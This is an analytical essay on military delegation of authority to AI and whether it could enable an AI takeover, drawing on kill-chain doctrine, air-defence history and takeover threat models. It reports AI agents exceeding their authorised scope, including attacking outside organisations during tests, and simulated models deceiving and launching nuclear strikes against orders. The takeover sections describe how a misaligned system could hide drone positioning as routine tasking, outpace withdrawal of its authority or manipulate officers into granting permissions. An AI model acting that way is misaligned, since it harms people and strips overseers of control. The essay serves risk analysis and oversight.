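# Will Armed Forces Give AI Enough Standing Authority to Make a Takeover Possible?

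## What does it mean to give a machine military authority?

Military authority is the right to direct armed forces and to decide when they use force. Governments grant it to senior commanders, who pass parts of it down the ranks, so a pilot who drops a bomb does so with permission from someone above her. Machines have held a small part of this authority for decades. Since the 1970s, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor's order. More recently, armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, steer drones and advise commanders. Some writers on the dangers of AI expect these uses to grow into a lasting role in command, and fear that an AI system with aims of its own could then use that role to seize power. Others think armed forces will not give AI nearly that much authority.

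Both sides are arguing about what a machine is allowed to do, which is easy to confuse with what it is able to do. The difference is easier to see by looking at where people grant permission in an ordinary attack.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck that might be a mobile missile launcher. The U.S. military then follows six steps, which officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. This account draws on the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* and the U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the American services.

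Before the drone took off, somebody exercised tasking authority, the power to assign missions and targets to units or weapons. In an American air campaign, the air commander issues an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions and targets for a set period, normally 24 hours. Staff begin detailed planning about 72 hours before the order takes effect, and they usually manage five orders at once: one whose results they are assessing, one that crews are flying and three in preparation.

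The truck is not in the day's order, so officers have to deal with it when it appears. In the find step, they decide whether the object on the screen deserves more attention. They may drop it, or enter it on the no-strike list if it turns out to be an ambulance. To fix the target, they point more sensors at it, confirm what and where it is, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. Then they track it. If they lose sight of it, they have to fix it again, or even find it again.

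Choice and approval both happen in the target step. Officers check the truck against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, where and against whom forces may use weapons. They estimate the harm to civilians and choose a suitable weapon, and then somebody approves the attack. That person holds engagement authority, the power to decide that a weapon will fire at a particular target. In the engage step, a crew must receive and understand the order. The crew and their controllers keep checking as the aircraft approaches, because a change on the ground may overturn the decision. The power to abort therefore lasts until the weapon can no longer be recalled. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. If the weapon plainly missed, a commander may authorise another attack.

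The level of command that holds engagement authority depends on the target. For targets in the day's order, the overall commander approves the missions and the air commander passes the authority to the crews who fly them. For unplanned targets, the U.S. Air Force recommends giving it to whichever command post has the best information about the situation, and the crew may need clearance from someone such as a controller aboard a radar aircraft. For certain sensitive targets, the authority stays at a level above the overall commander.

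The roles of all these people are harder to keep separate in flight than on paper. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can find, fix, track and attack a target by itself, and the U.S. Department of Defense expects a much shorter approval process when that happens. The manual's guidance was meant for aircraft with crews or remote pilots. The process would shorten in the same way if software did the finding and fixing, but it would then be much harder to tell who approved what.

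### How commanders hand authority down

The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) defines authority as "the right and power to judge, act or command". In the same manual, delegation lets subordinates decide and act in the commander's name in specified areas. The commander stays accountable for the outcome. Under an older U.S. Army manual, too, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Under Australian law, a commander may be criminally responsible for a subordinate's war crime if he knew of it, or was reckless about it, and failed to take reasonable steps within his power.

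Modern armed forces deliberately delegate a great deal. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* describes mission command, in which a senior officer states the intent and leaves its execution to people nearer the fighting. This works partly because the subordinate is a person who can question an unclear order or refuse an unlawful one, and who knows she may be court-martialed for abusing her discretion. A machine provides none of these safeguards. The commander would remain fully responsible but lose the usual means of holding a subordinate accountable, which is one reason to expect officers to be wary of delegating to machines.

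Armed forces delegate much of the authority to use force through rules of engagement. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, covers the standing rules that took effect in June 2005. Under these rules, a unit commander always has the right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or a clear show of hostile intent, and need not call headquarters first. Higher authorities can also declare an enemy force hostile, after which units may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything threatening. But only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise American forces to defend designated foreign forces or civilians.

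People in armed forces already hold two kinds of authority. Standing authority stays in force until someone withdraws it, so no human has to approve each act. A unit's right to defend itself is one example. Episodic authority covers only one mission, place or short period, after which a human must grant it again, as the air commander does with each day's tasking order.

Weapons can have either standing or episodic authority. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects many warships, has something close to standing authority while its crew leave it in automatic mode, because it can fire at anything that meets the criteria they set. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts for enemy radars and dives into them, has episodic authority, which ends with its one flight. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, points towards episodic authority, since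 it calls for autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match their commanders' intentions. But if an officer renews a permission every morning without looking at it, formally episodic authority becomes standing authority in practice.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

A machine's authority is what it is permitted to do, as distinct from its autonomy, which is what it can do without an operator. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, one of several cases in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, can do more alone than they are permitted to. An Altius can recognise and track targets, coordinate with other drones and carry out a whole mission without an operator. Anduril has marketed it as a weapon with an operator who supervises and can step in. But the company's chief executive said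 in a 2023 interview that when the drone finds a target, the operator must still decide whether to attack.

An armed force could therefore enlarge a machine's role without buying anything. Whether a drone like the Altius waits for human approval before acting probably depends largely on settings and orders. A brochure describing what a weapon can do doesn't show that machines have taken over, and the way the weapon operates today doesn't guarantee that people will keep the same control over it.

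Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement was in place in a given attack. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the strike.

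Even with good information, it may be unclear who chose the targets. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. Aerial reconnaissance found the formation twenty minutes before the launch, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. A human picked the formation, but if the swarm searched the area for each tank, the software would have to judge which tanks had belonged to the formation. A commander who approved the attack on the formation has not obviously approved that search.

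### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human's place in relation to a "loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. The word goes back at least to a 1965 study for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, set out the three terms now in use. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets while somebody watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with nobody watching or able to override it. The Altius, as Anduril's chief executive described it, has a human in the loop. The Phalanx in automatic mode has a human on the loop, and the Harpy has humans out of the loop once it is searching for targets.

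These terms describe how a weapon is supervised but don't specify how long its authority lasts. The Harpy operates unsupervised for a single flight, whereas a Phalanx may operate for weeks under its crew's supervision. For a takeover, how long the authority lasts might matter more than whether anyone supervises it, though the usual discussion of humans "in the loop" tends to obscure this.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should drop the vocabulary of the loop altogether. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of a driver who has switched on adaptive cruise control. She is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but on it if it covers only keeping speed and distance. The same ambiguity arises with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside its fighters. A pilot will "call the plays", as a former Air Force Secretary put it,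 and the drones will work out how to execute them. The pilot could be described as either in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

DiNapoli's more damaging objection is that the terms set no minimum for the quality of human involvement. An officer who clicks "approve" without reading counts as in the loop just as much as one who studies a target for an hour. Human Rights Watch recognized part of this problem in 2012, when it classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

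The vocabulary lacks a distinction between formal authority, which the rules assign, and effective authority, which belongs to the person or system whose judgement actually settles the outcome. The example critics cite most is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to select people as bombing targets. Lavender is a decision-support system, software that finds or recommends targets for a human to approve, so formal authority stayed with Israeli officers. One of them recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". If he described his own role accurately, effective authority had largely passed to the software.

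### Why weapons enter accounts of AI takeover

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, one such system, or many copies of it, gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Weapons matter in accounts of takeover because people who discover that a system is working against them can try to switch it off, and a system that directed weapons might be able to stop them. A system would have to get past locks, codes and guards to steal that control, but if armed forces had already given it standing authority, it would only have to misuse it. An ordinary malfunction is a different danger. A Phalanx that fires on a friendly aircraft may kill people, but it has no further plan, and the crew can turn it off. Accounts of takeover require a system that can form plans and conceal them, so they mostly concern frontier models,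 the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, rather than the guidance software in a drone. Weapons are only one of several routes to takeover that they describe.

### The dispute

Sceptics of the military route to takeover expect armed forces to keep giving software one function, such as steering or sorting images, for one operation, under somebody who answers for the result. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), an essay from the US National Defense University, is the closest to an official account of this arrangement. Annett and Giordano object to calling a whole system autonomous just because some of its functions are. They would give software more latitude in compiling intelligence, but would require immediate human evaluation and approval whenever it designates or attacks a target. They accept that this takes time, and think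 the delay is worthwhile because it leaves room for judgement. But this is a recommendation, and the sceptics' case depends on a prediction that commanders will still accept the delay when they are losing. The best reason to expect that is probably self-interest, since commanders answer for whatever the machine does.

The opposing claim is that pressure will erode human supervision. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that more sensors, masses of autonomous machines and denser networks will make the kill chain faster and more complicated. A human who must approve each step will slow it down, and because each late decision leaves the next one based on older information, small delays add up to large failures. Hill and Gerras conclude, with regret, that machines able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are "probably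 inevitable". Others add that jamming cuts the link to the operator, or that there will be too few operators to supervise every machine.

Official language has already moved somewhat in this direction. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Three years later Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said of keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore". DiNapoli reads such remarks as a shift in the Pentagon's approach, but they are only remarks, and Martell's is compatible with a human on the loop.

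A third claim is that machines can gain effective authority while humans keep formal authority. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software without the required checks, or quietly change its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. Each habit formally keeps a human in the loop but amounts to "de facto control by machines". If this is right, sceptics who rely on the published rules could be wrong about who decides, even if they describe those rules correctly.

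The evidence for it is thin so far. Hill and Gerras reason from the psychology of overload and from officers' recollections of Lavender, and they have no measurements of how often approvers overrule a machine. Lavender also had no aims of its own, and the officer who had 20 seconds to decide could have rejected any target. That veto would help against a misaligned system only if a person working that fast would notice the one recommendation that served some other purpose.

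## Which delegated powers would matter for an AI takeover?

Lavender commanded no weapons and made no plans, so it could not have seized power, however carelessly officers checked its recommendations. Most of the authority that armed forces give to machines would be just as useless in a takeover. Whether broader authority would be dangerous depends on what a misaligned system would need to take over, which several writers have tried to work out.

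### Many copies and a base to defend

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that people build AI systems about as capable as a skilled human, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. He considers only whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would try.

His answer depends on how many copies of an AI system could be run. Developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run one copy of it. On his estimate, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The estimate assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and relies on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. But the argument would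 hold even if the estimate were much too high, because a tenth as many copies would still outnumber American forces ten to one.

The copies would run on servers, so people who realised what was happening could attack the main data centres or shut them down. Karnofsky therefore thinks the copies would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might get one by recruiting human allies to rent it, or by deceiving the company whose servers they already occupy. He adds that if they already operated many drones and other military equipment, they could probably defend territory without much difficulty, or strike a deal with a government that would help them. Once they had enough weapons, people might hesitate to attack them, as people now hesitate to attack many small countries.

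In this account, the AI first uses weapons to prevent a shutdown, and conquest comes later. Preventing a shutdown is easier than defeating every army in the world, but the system must still be able to aim weapons at the people who come to switch it off, move those weapons to the right place beforehand, and keep them working until it has built something sturdier.

### Soldiers as a check on power

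People could also lose power without any AI plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, it suggests that the need for a motivated army gave rulers a reason to extend political rights and pay for schools. If machines do the work and the fighting, governments have less reason to serve their citizens. Organisations that keep humans in charge will lose ground to rivals that don't, so each has an incentive to hand more control to AI, even if nobody wants the final result.

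The military part of this argument is open to doubt. Many democracies ended conscription decades ago and still hold free elections, so voters' influence doesn't seem to depend closely on how many of them serve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long war between major powers could interrupt that progress, for instance by destroying chip factories.

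But soldiers also matter because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to serve soon collapsed. If software commanded the weapons, a small group could attempt a coup with very few accomplices. They would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and would have hardly anyone else to monitor it, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself even if humans had started the coup.

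### How a takeover differs from a disaster

Military AI could do terrible harm without a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and as existential when humanity can never recover its full potential. A takeover is existential because it lasts, whereas a war that began with a faulty sensor might be catastrophic without being existential.

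Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt. They sorted loss of control into three degrees. People can contain a "deviation" fairly easily and a "bounded" loss only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss is permanent, as human extinction would be. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both measures, and they warn that the boundaries are inexact. For military delegation, the difficulty of interrupting the harm is the more useful measure because it separates temporary harm from a lasting change in who is in control.

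Humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If two armies' automated defences turned a border incident into a war that neither government wanted, both governments would have lost control of events, but no machine would have gained it. Evidence that machines fire without approval or cause accidents is therefore not enough to show a route to takeover, which would also require an AI system that could keep whatever control it had.

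### What makes a grant of authority dangerous

These accounts suggest six properties that would make a grant of authority dangerous. One is breadth, meaning the range of targets and the area the grant covers. To prevent its own shutdown, a system must be able to attack the people who would shut it down, who may be its own side's engineers or police. Permission to fire at incoming missiles would not allow such attacks.

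How long a permission lasts matters because a hostile system may have to wait for a good opportunity. Karnofsky expects such systems to behave well for a long time while they look for one. A system whose permission lapses every evening can't count on having it when the opportunity comes, unless officers renew it out of habit.

The total number of weapons controlled by copies of one model also matters. If those copies direct ten thousand drones, a single fault in training might be enough to make the whole fleet revolt, because every copy would have it. If a thousand unrelated programs directed the same drones, all the programs would have to go wrong in the same way at the same time for that to happen.

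Tasking authority, the power to choose missions, would let an AI system use a large number of weapons as a coordinated force. A system with only engagement authority can fire at targets within a mission that somebody else has set. If it also has tasking authority, it decides where the weapons will be next week. It could station drones around a data centre and describe this as routine air defence, and every order would look legitimate until it used the drones.

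Whether a system can resist having its authority withdrawn depends largely on whether it can act before people stop it. They have to notice that something is wrong, agree on what to do and cut the system off. Suppose this takes six hours, mostly because officers argue about whether they are looking at a malfunction. A system that needs a day to reposition its drones will fail, but one that has already positioned them may need only minutes. Chin and colleagues treat a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening as a condition of being in control. A commander who cannot see or act in time lacks that loop, even if she keeps every formal power. The system could lengthen the delay by hiding its actions or running copies elsewhere. Officers might also delay if they were in a battle they expected to lose without the software.

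The last property is independence from human crews, fuel and repair. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) points out that armed machines can do only so much damage before they run out of supplies, and therefore likens losing control of one such machine to a factory accident. For now, much the same limit applies to a whole fleet. Suppose a system directs 5,000 one-way attack drones and human crews can launch 500 a day. If the crews cooperate, it could keep attacking for ten days. Once they realise what it is doing and stop launching, it has only the drones already in the air, which will soon run out of power.

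Dubber and Lazar worry more about military software that carries out cyberattacks, because it can copy itself and strike without fuel or ammunition. The distinction is fair, but such software still needs computers and electricity, which people maintain.

A low score on one property can cancel high scores on the others, so the threshold has to combine them. Delegation would make a takeover possible if two conditions were met. First, one model, counting all its copies, would need standing authority to assign missions to enough weapons to hold off the forces that still obeyed humans. Second, people would have to be unable to withdraw that authority before the system used it. How long the system could hold out would depend on how much its weapons needed human crews. If it could last only a few days, it would have to gain something permanent in that time, such as a deal with a government.

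### Five cases compared

Existing and hypothetical systems differ widely on these properties. The ratings below are rough judgements about typical designs. The nuclear case assumes a state has automated the decision to launch.

| Property | Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Drone that homes alone | Swarm controller | Planning agent that issues orders to thousands of drones | Nuclear launch system |
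|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of targets and area | Low: incoming objects near one ship | Low: one target or one type of target | Medium: many targets in one area | High: a whole front | Medium: a fixed list of targets, but across continents |
| Duration | High: as long as the crew leave it on | Low: part of one flight | Low: one operation | High, if officers renew it without review | High: possibly years |
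| Weapons under one model or its copies | Low: the guns on one ship | Low: copies cannot act together | Medium: tens or hundreds | High: thousands | High: possibly hundreds of warheads |
| Power to choose missions | None | None | Low: it divides targets within one mission | High | None, if it follows a fixed plan |
| Ability to resist withdrawal | None: the crew can turn it off | High, but only until impact | Low, or medium if jamming cuts the link | Medium to high: it can conceal plans and move weapons first | Low for a simple device, high for a system that can make threats |
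| Independence from crews, fuel and repair | Low | Low: each drone attacks once | Low | Low now, higher if robots take over supply | High for one launch, low afterwards |

The gun scores high only on duration, and all it can do in that time is respond to incoming missiles. A drone that homes in on its target without an operator may be impossible to recall, but its authority ends when its flight does. Even if an army flew a thousand of these drones with identical software, they would still be separate weapons, because the copies cannot make plans or coordinate.

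A swarm controller is closer to the threshold than it looks. If an armed force let one controller run every swarm on a front and left it running between operations, the controller would gradually become a planning agent without anyone having to approve a new kind of weapon.

The planning agent is the only case that scores high on all three of duration, numbers and choice of missions. Its main weakness is its dependence on crews. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that defence contractors have already built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes attacks for soldiers to carry out. These contractors have also partnered with leading AI developers, and Fujimoto and Benz think they will probably use frontier models to improve such tools. This doesn't show that an armed force has let software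 assign missions without human approval, but it suggests that anyone worried about takeover should watch the command software more closely than the weapons.

The nuclear system could kill far more people than any of the others. If it only followed a fixed rule, it could cause a catastrophe but gain nothing from it. A misaligned frontier model with launch authority would be much more serious because it could make threats, although carrying them out might destroy the power stations and kill the technicians its own computers depended on.

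### Authority and access

So far the comparison has assumed that a system stays within the powers people gave it. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do, from its "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. In a military setting, this is the difference between authority and access. A planning program might have authority only to propose patrol routes, but also have access to drones because the account it runs under can send them orders.

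A misaligned system could abuse the authority it was given or act beyond it. If it was authorised to task drones and used that authority to place them around a data centre, a monitor that looked for rule-breaking would find nothing. If it sent attack orders through an account it was only permitted to read, it would be exceeding its authority, and a good monitor might catch it.

In 2026 AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents went beyond their authorised scope. OpenAI found in July that a group of its agents taking a test of hacking skill had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall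 Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

None of these cases involved weapons. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and they were not trying to seize power. But hundreds of agents acted together against an outside target without permission, so it would be unwise to rely on written limits alone.

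Some experiments in a military setting support the same conclusion. Fujimoto and Benz describe work by Xu and colleagues (2025), who placed twelve language models in simulated situations and found cases where models deceived without being told to, and even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. A model in a simulation may behave differently from one connected to real weapons, and developers have since replaced the models in that study. The results are still a reason to assess a system by what it can access as well as by what it is authorized to do.

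An AI system's access can also grow while its authority stays the same. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2022 strategy for joint command and control aims to combine information from every kind of force so that commanders can decide faster. According to Fujimoto and Benz, one of its lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. Each new connection adds something that an AI system might misuse, even though the integration gives no AI model the power to order a launch. By contrast, Stix and colleagues recommend that an organisation ask whether a system needs each connection, consider every action the connection could enable, and grant only the permissions the task requires.

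Formal authority is still useful to a misaligned system that can get access without it. An authorised order reaches crews through the usual channel, in the usual format, from a source they have obeyed for months. An intruder would have to imitate all of that, and could be exposed if anyone called headquarters to check.

### Would a capable AI need permission?

Some accounts of takeover suggest that AI wouldn't need armed forces to delegate any power to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Karnofsky summarises, imagines a system so much more intelligent than people that it could hack software across the world, manipulate human psychology and develop weapons able to overpower any army. Karnofsky thinks AI could be dangerous even without such abilities. He expects AI to operate military equipment eventually, but he says a takeover wouldn't strictly require this, since copies of a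 human-level AI could make money, recruit people and develop biological weapons.

This objection is right about the most capable systems. If Bostrom's system existed, an armed force would gain very little by refusing to give it authority. But a weaker system working from outside the armed forces would risk exposure at each step. A person it tried to recruit might go to the police, or an engineer might notice odd activity on the servers. Standing tasking authority would let it skip many of these steps, because people would already have bought the weapons, fuelled them and connected them to the network.

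Delegation therefore lowers the ability an AI system would need to take over. It matters most for systems that could plan a takeover but could not carry one out without delegated powers. Nobody knows how wide this range of ability is. If AI developers passed through it in a few months, military delegation would hardly matter, since armed forces usually take years to buy equipment and change their procedures. If progress were slower, armed forces would have time to delegate a great deal of authority to systems within the range.

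A persuasive system might also ask for more authority. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting extra permissions. An officer might grant them to fix a delay in the approval process, unaware that she is carrying out part of the system's plan. The grant would be formally valid, which makes it harder to treat delegation and theft as separate ways for a system to gain power.

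### Would one force's weapons be enough?

A planning agent in charge of every American drone would still face the rest of the American military and every other country's armed forces. Governments that use AI might also defend against one another's systems. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies and states would not help if AI systems had goals different from humans' and coordinated with one another. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

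That reply assumes that the AIs would coordinate, which is the hardest part to establish. Karnofsky stipulates this at the start of his essay and doesn't argue for it there. Rival developers might train models with no aims in common, and hostile armies might use those models against each other. A misaligned model on one side could then gain more by exposing its counterpart than by joining it. Copies of a single model seem much more likely to cooperate, because they would probably share whatever aims their training had produced.

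A better reply is that a system wouldn't have to defeat everyone at once. It might need only to hold a base, or to help a small group take over one powerful state, which would give it that state's factories and data centres as well as its weapons. Karnofsky compares such a base to a small country, but other governments tolerate small countries partly because they pose no threat to everyone else. A base full of hostile machines would give rival powers an unusually good reason to act together, if they recognised the threat. Karnofsky thinks they might not, because its scale could stay ambiguous while the base grew.

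The objection probably holds for most single grants of authority, because a few thousand drones in one army would not be enough for a takeover. The objection is much weaker if the grant covers most of a major power's forces, or if several armed forces depend on the same model. Allies often buy the same equipment. If ten of them bought command software built on one frontier model, a flaw in that model could affect all ten at once. To assess the risk, a defence ministry would need to count the weapons across the alliance, not only its own.

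## What do air and missile defences show about standing permission to fire?

The guns and missiles that protect ships, bases and cities are the main weapons that armed forces have let fire without prior human approval. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defences with an automatic mode that people supervise. The record of these defences shows how readily officers turn that mode on and whether they withdraw permission to fire when something goes wrong.

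### What the crew sets and what the machine decides

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all select and attack targets under defined conditions without a human firing each shot. The systems differ a good deal in how much the crew can decide in advance.

Phalanx is the simplest of these defences. The crew choose the sector the gun may cover and the kinds of movement that count as a threat, then switch it to automatic. Its radar searches for objects that match, and the computer opens fire and corrects its aim by comparing the paths of the bullets and the target. The system selects targets by their movement and cannot distinguish friendly objects from hostile ones. The crew can order it to hold fire or take it out of automatic mode, and a full magazine lasts only about 20 seconds of firing. The US Army mounts the same gun on trailers to shoot down rockets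 and mortar bombs aimed at its bases. Friendly helicopters share that airspace, so crews have to block out sectors or hold fire while an aircraft passes.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, lets the crew hand over one function at a time to the computer. They do this with "doctrines", rules that they set beforehand and can switch on separately (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). One doctrine labels each aircraft as friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, course and reply to a radio query. Under another, called Auto SM after the ship's Standard Missiles, the computer picks out threatening targets but a sailor has to fire. Under Auto-Special, the computer fires at anything that meets the limits the crew have set, unless somebody halts it.

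Patriot, the US Army's mobile missile system, gives its crew a cruder choice between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who draws on more than 35 years of work with the system in *Patriot Wars*, considers the automatic mode almost all-or-nothing because it gives operators very few chances to influence what the computer does next.

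Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and screens out those heading for open ground, using a map of protected areas that people drew up beforehand. Operators usually approve the launch, though the system can reportedly fire automatically too. Even when operators approve it, the computer has already selected which rockets are worth intercepting.

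### How much time a crew has

Armed forces use automatic modes mainly because some attacks leave too little time for anyone to approve each shot. Simple geometry shows how little. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile that skims the sea until it is close. The distance to the horizon from a height *h* is roughly √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Engineers increase *R* by a third because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which gives about 4.12 × √*h* kilometres when *h* is in metres. The missile has some height of its own, so its horizon distance adds to the ship's. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres:

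4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres per second covers it in about 28 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time to decide. Suppose the radar needs five seconds to confirm that the object is real, the ship's interceptors average 900 metres per second, and they must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The crew then have about 65 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile, and about 12 seconds for the faster one. If they also wanted to see whether the first interceptor had missed before launching a second, they would have to fire the first about five seconds after the faster missile appeared. The radar would only just have confirmed the missile by then, leaving them almost no time to decide.

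Hawley is wary of automation, but he thinks that even a single ballistic missile leaves too little time for a human to take a direct part. He also accepts that people approving each shot could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

The argument from speed is sound, but people often use it to support too much. Although nobody can approve each shot, the permission need not last for months, since an officer can spend an hour deciding whether to switch the automatic mode on and can switch it off when the danger passes. Better sensors can also give people more time. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres would detect the same missile from about 400 kilometres away, which leaves more than six minutes even at the higher speed. The calculation also applies only to weapons already on their way. An army choosing which buildings to bomb next week faces a different kind of pressure, even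 if software could choose them faster.

### How an emergency mode became the normal one

The need for speed is only part of the reason Patriot came to fire automatically. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the rules behind its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and misidentification is much more likely. Early studies found its automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was already available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

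In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched on Patriot's automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. In 1992, he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automation in air defence. The Army then cut crews' training and assigned less experienced people to operate Patriot. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

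Within twenty years the Army had gone from advising against the mode to treating it as normal. It upgraded the system for ballistic missiles over that time, but it extended the permission mostly because one use seemed to go well. This is probably the best historical support for the view that armed forces give machines more authority once they have an option that works. Navy practice is the best evidence that this is not inevitable. Aegis can do much the same things as Patriot, but Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy trained sailors to doubt the equipment and had several of them identify each contact, which they could do by hand even in an automatic mode. The two services had similar technology and similarly little time to respond, yet they delegated quite different amounts of effective authority.

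### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. These were two of the eleven Patriot engagements Hawley counts, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18%.

The system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot, so they kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

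That precaution had put a human decision back into the process, but it failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so his order caused the first available launcher to fire. Since there was no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found the F-18. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had shot at an aircraft.

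Kahn and colleagues report that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and technical failures. It judged the system's operating philosophy, displays and software badly suited to the mission. An Army board of inquiry criticised training that relied on rote drills. It also recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

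*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought its software. It traces the malfunction to a gap between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its code, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. If this is right, no amount of training would have made supervision reliable. But crew trust mattered too. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described it as an automated system with a human override, but an override helps little when the crew sees no reason to doubt the computer.

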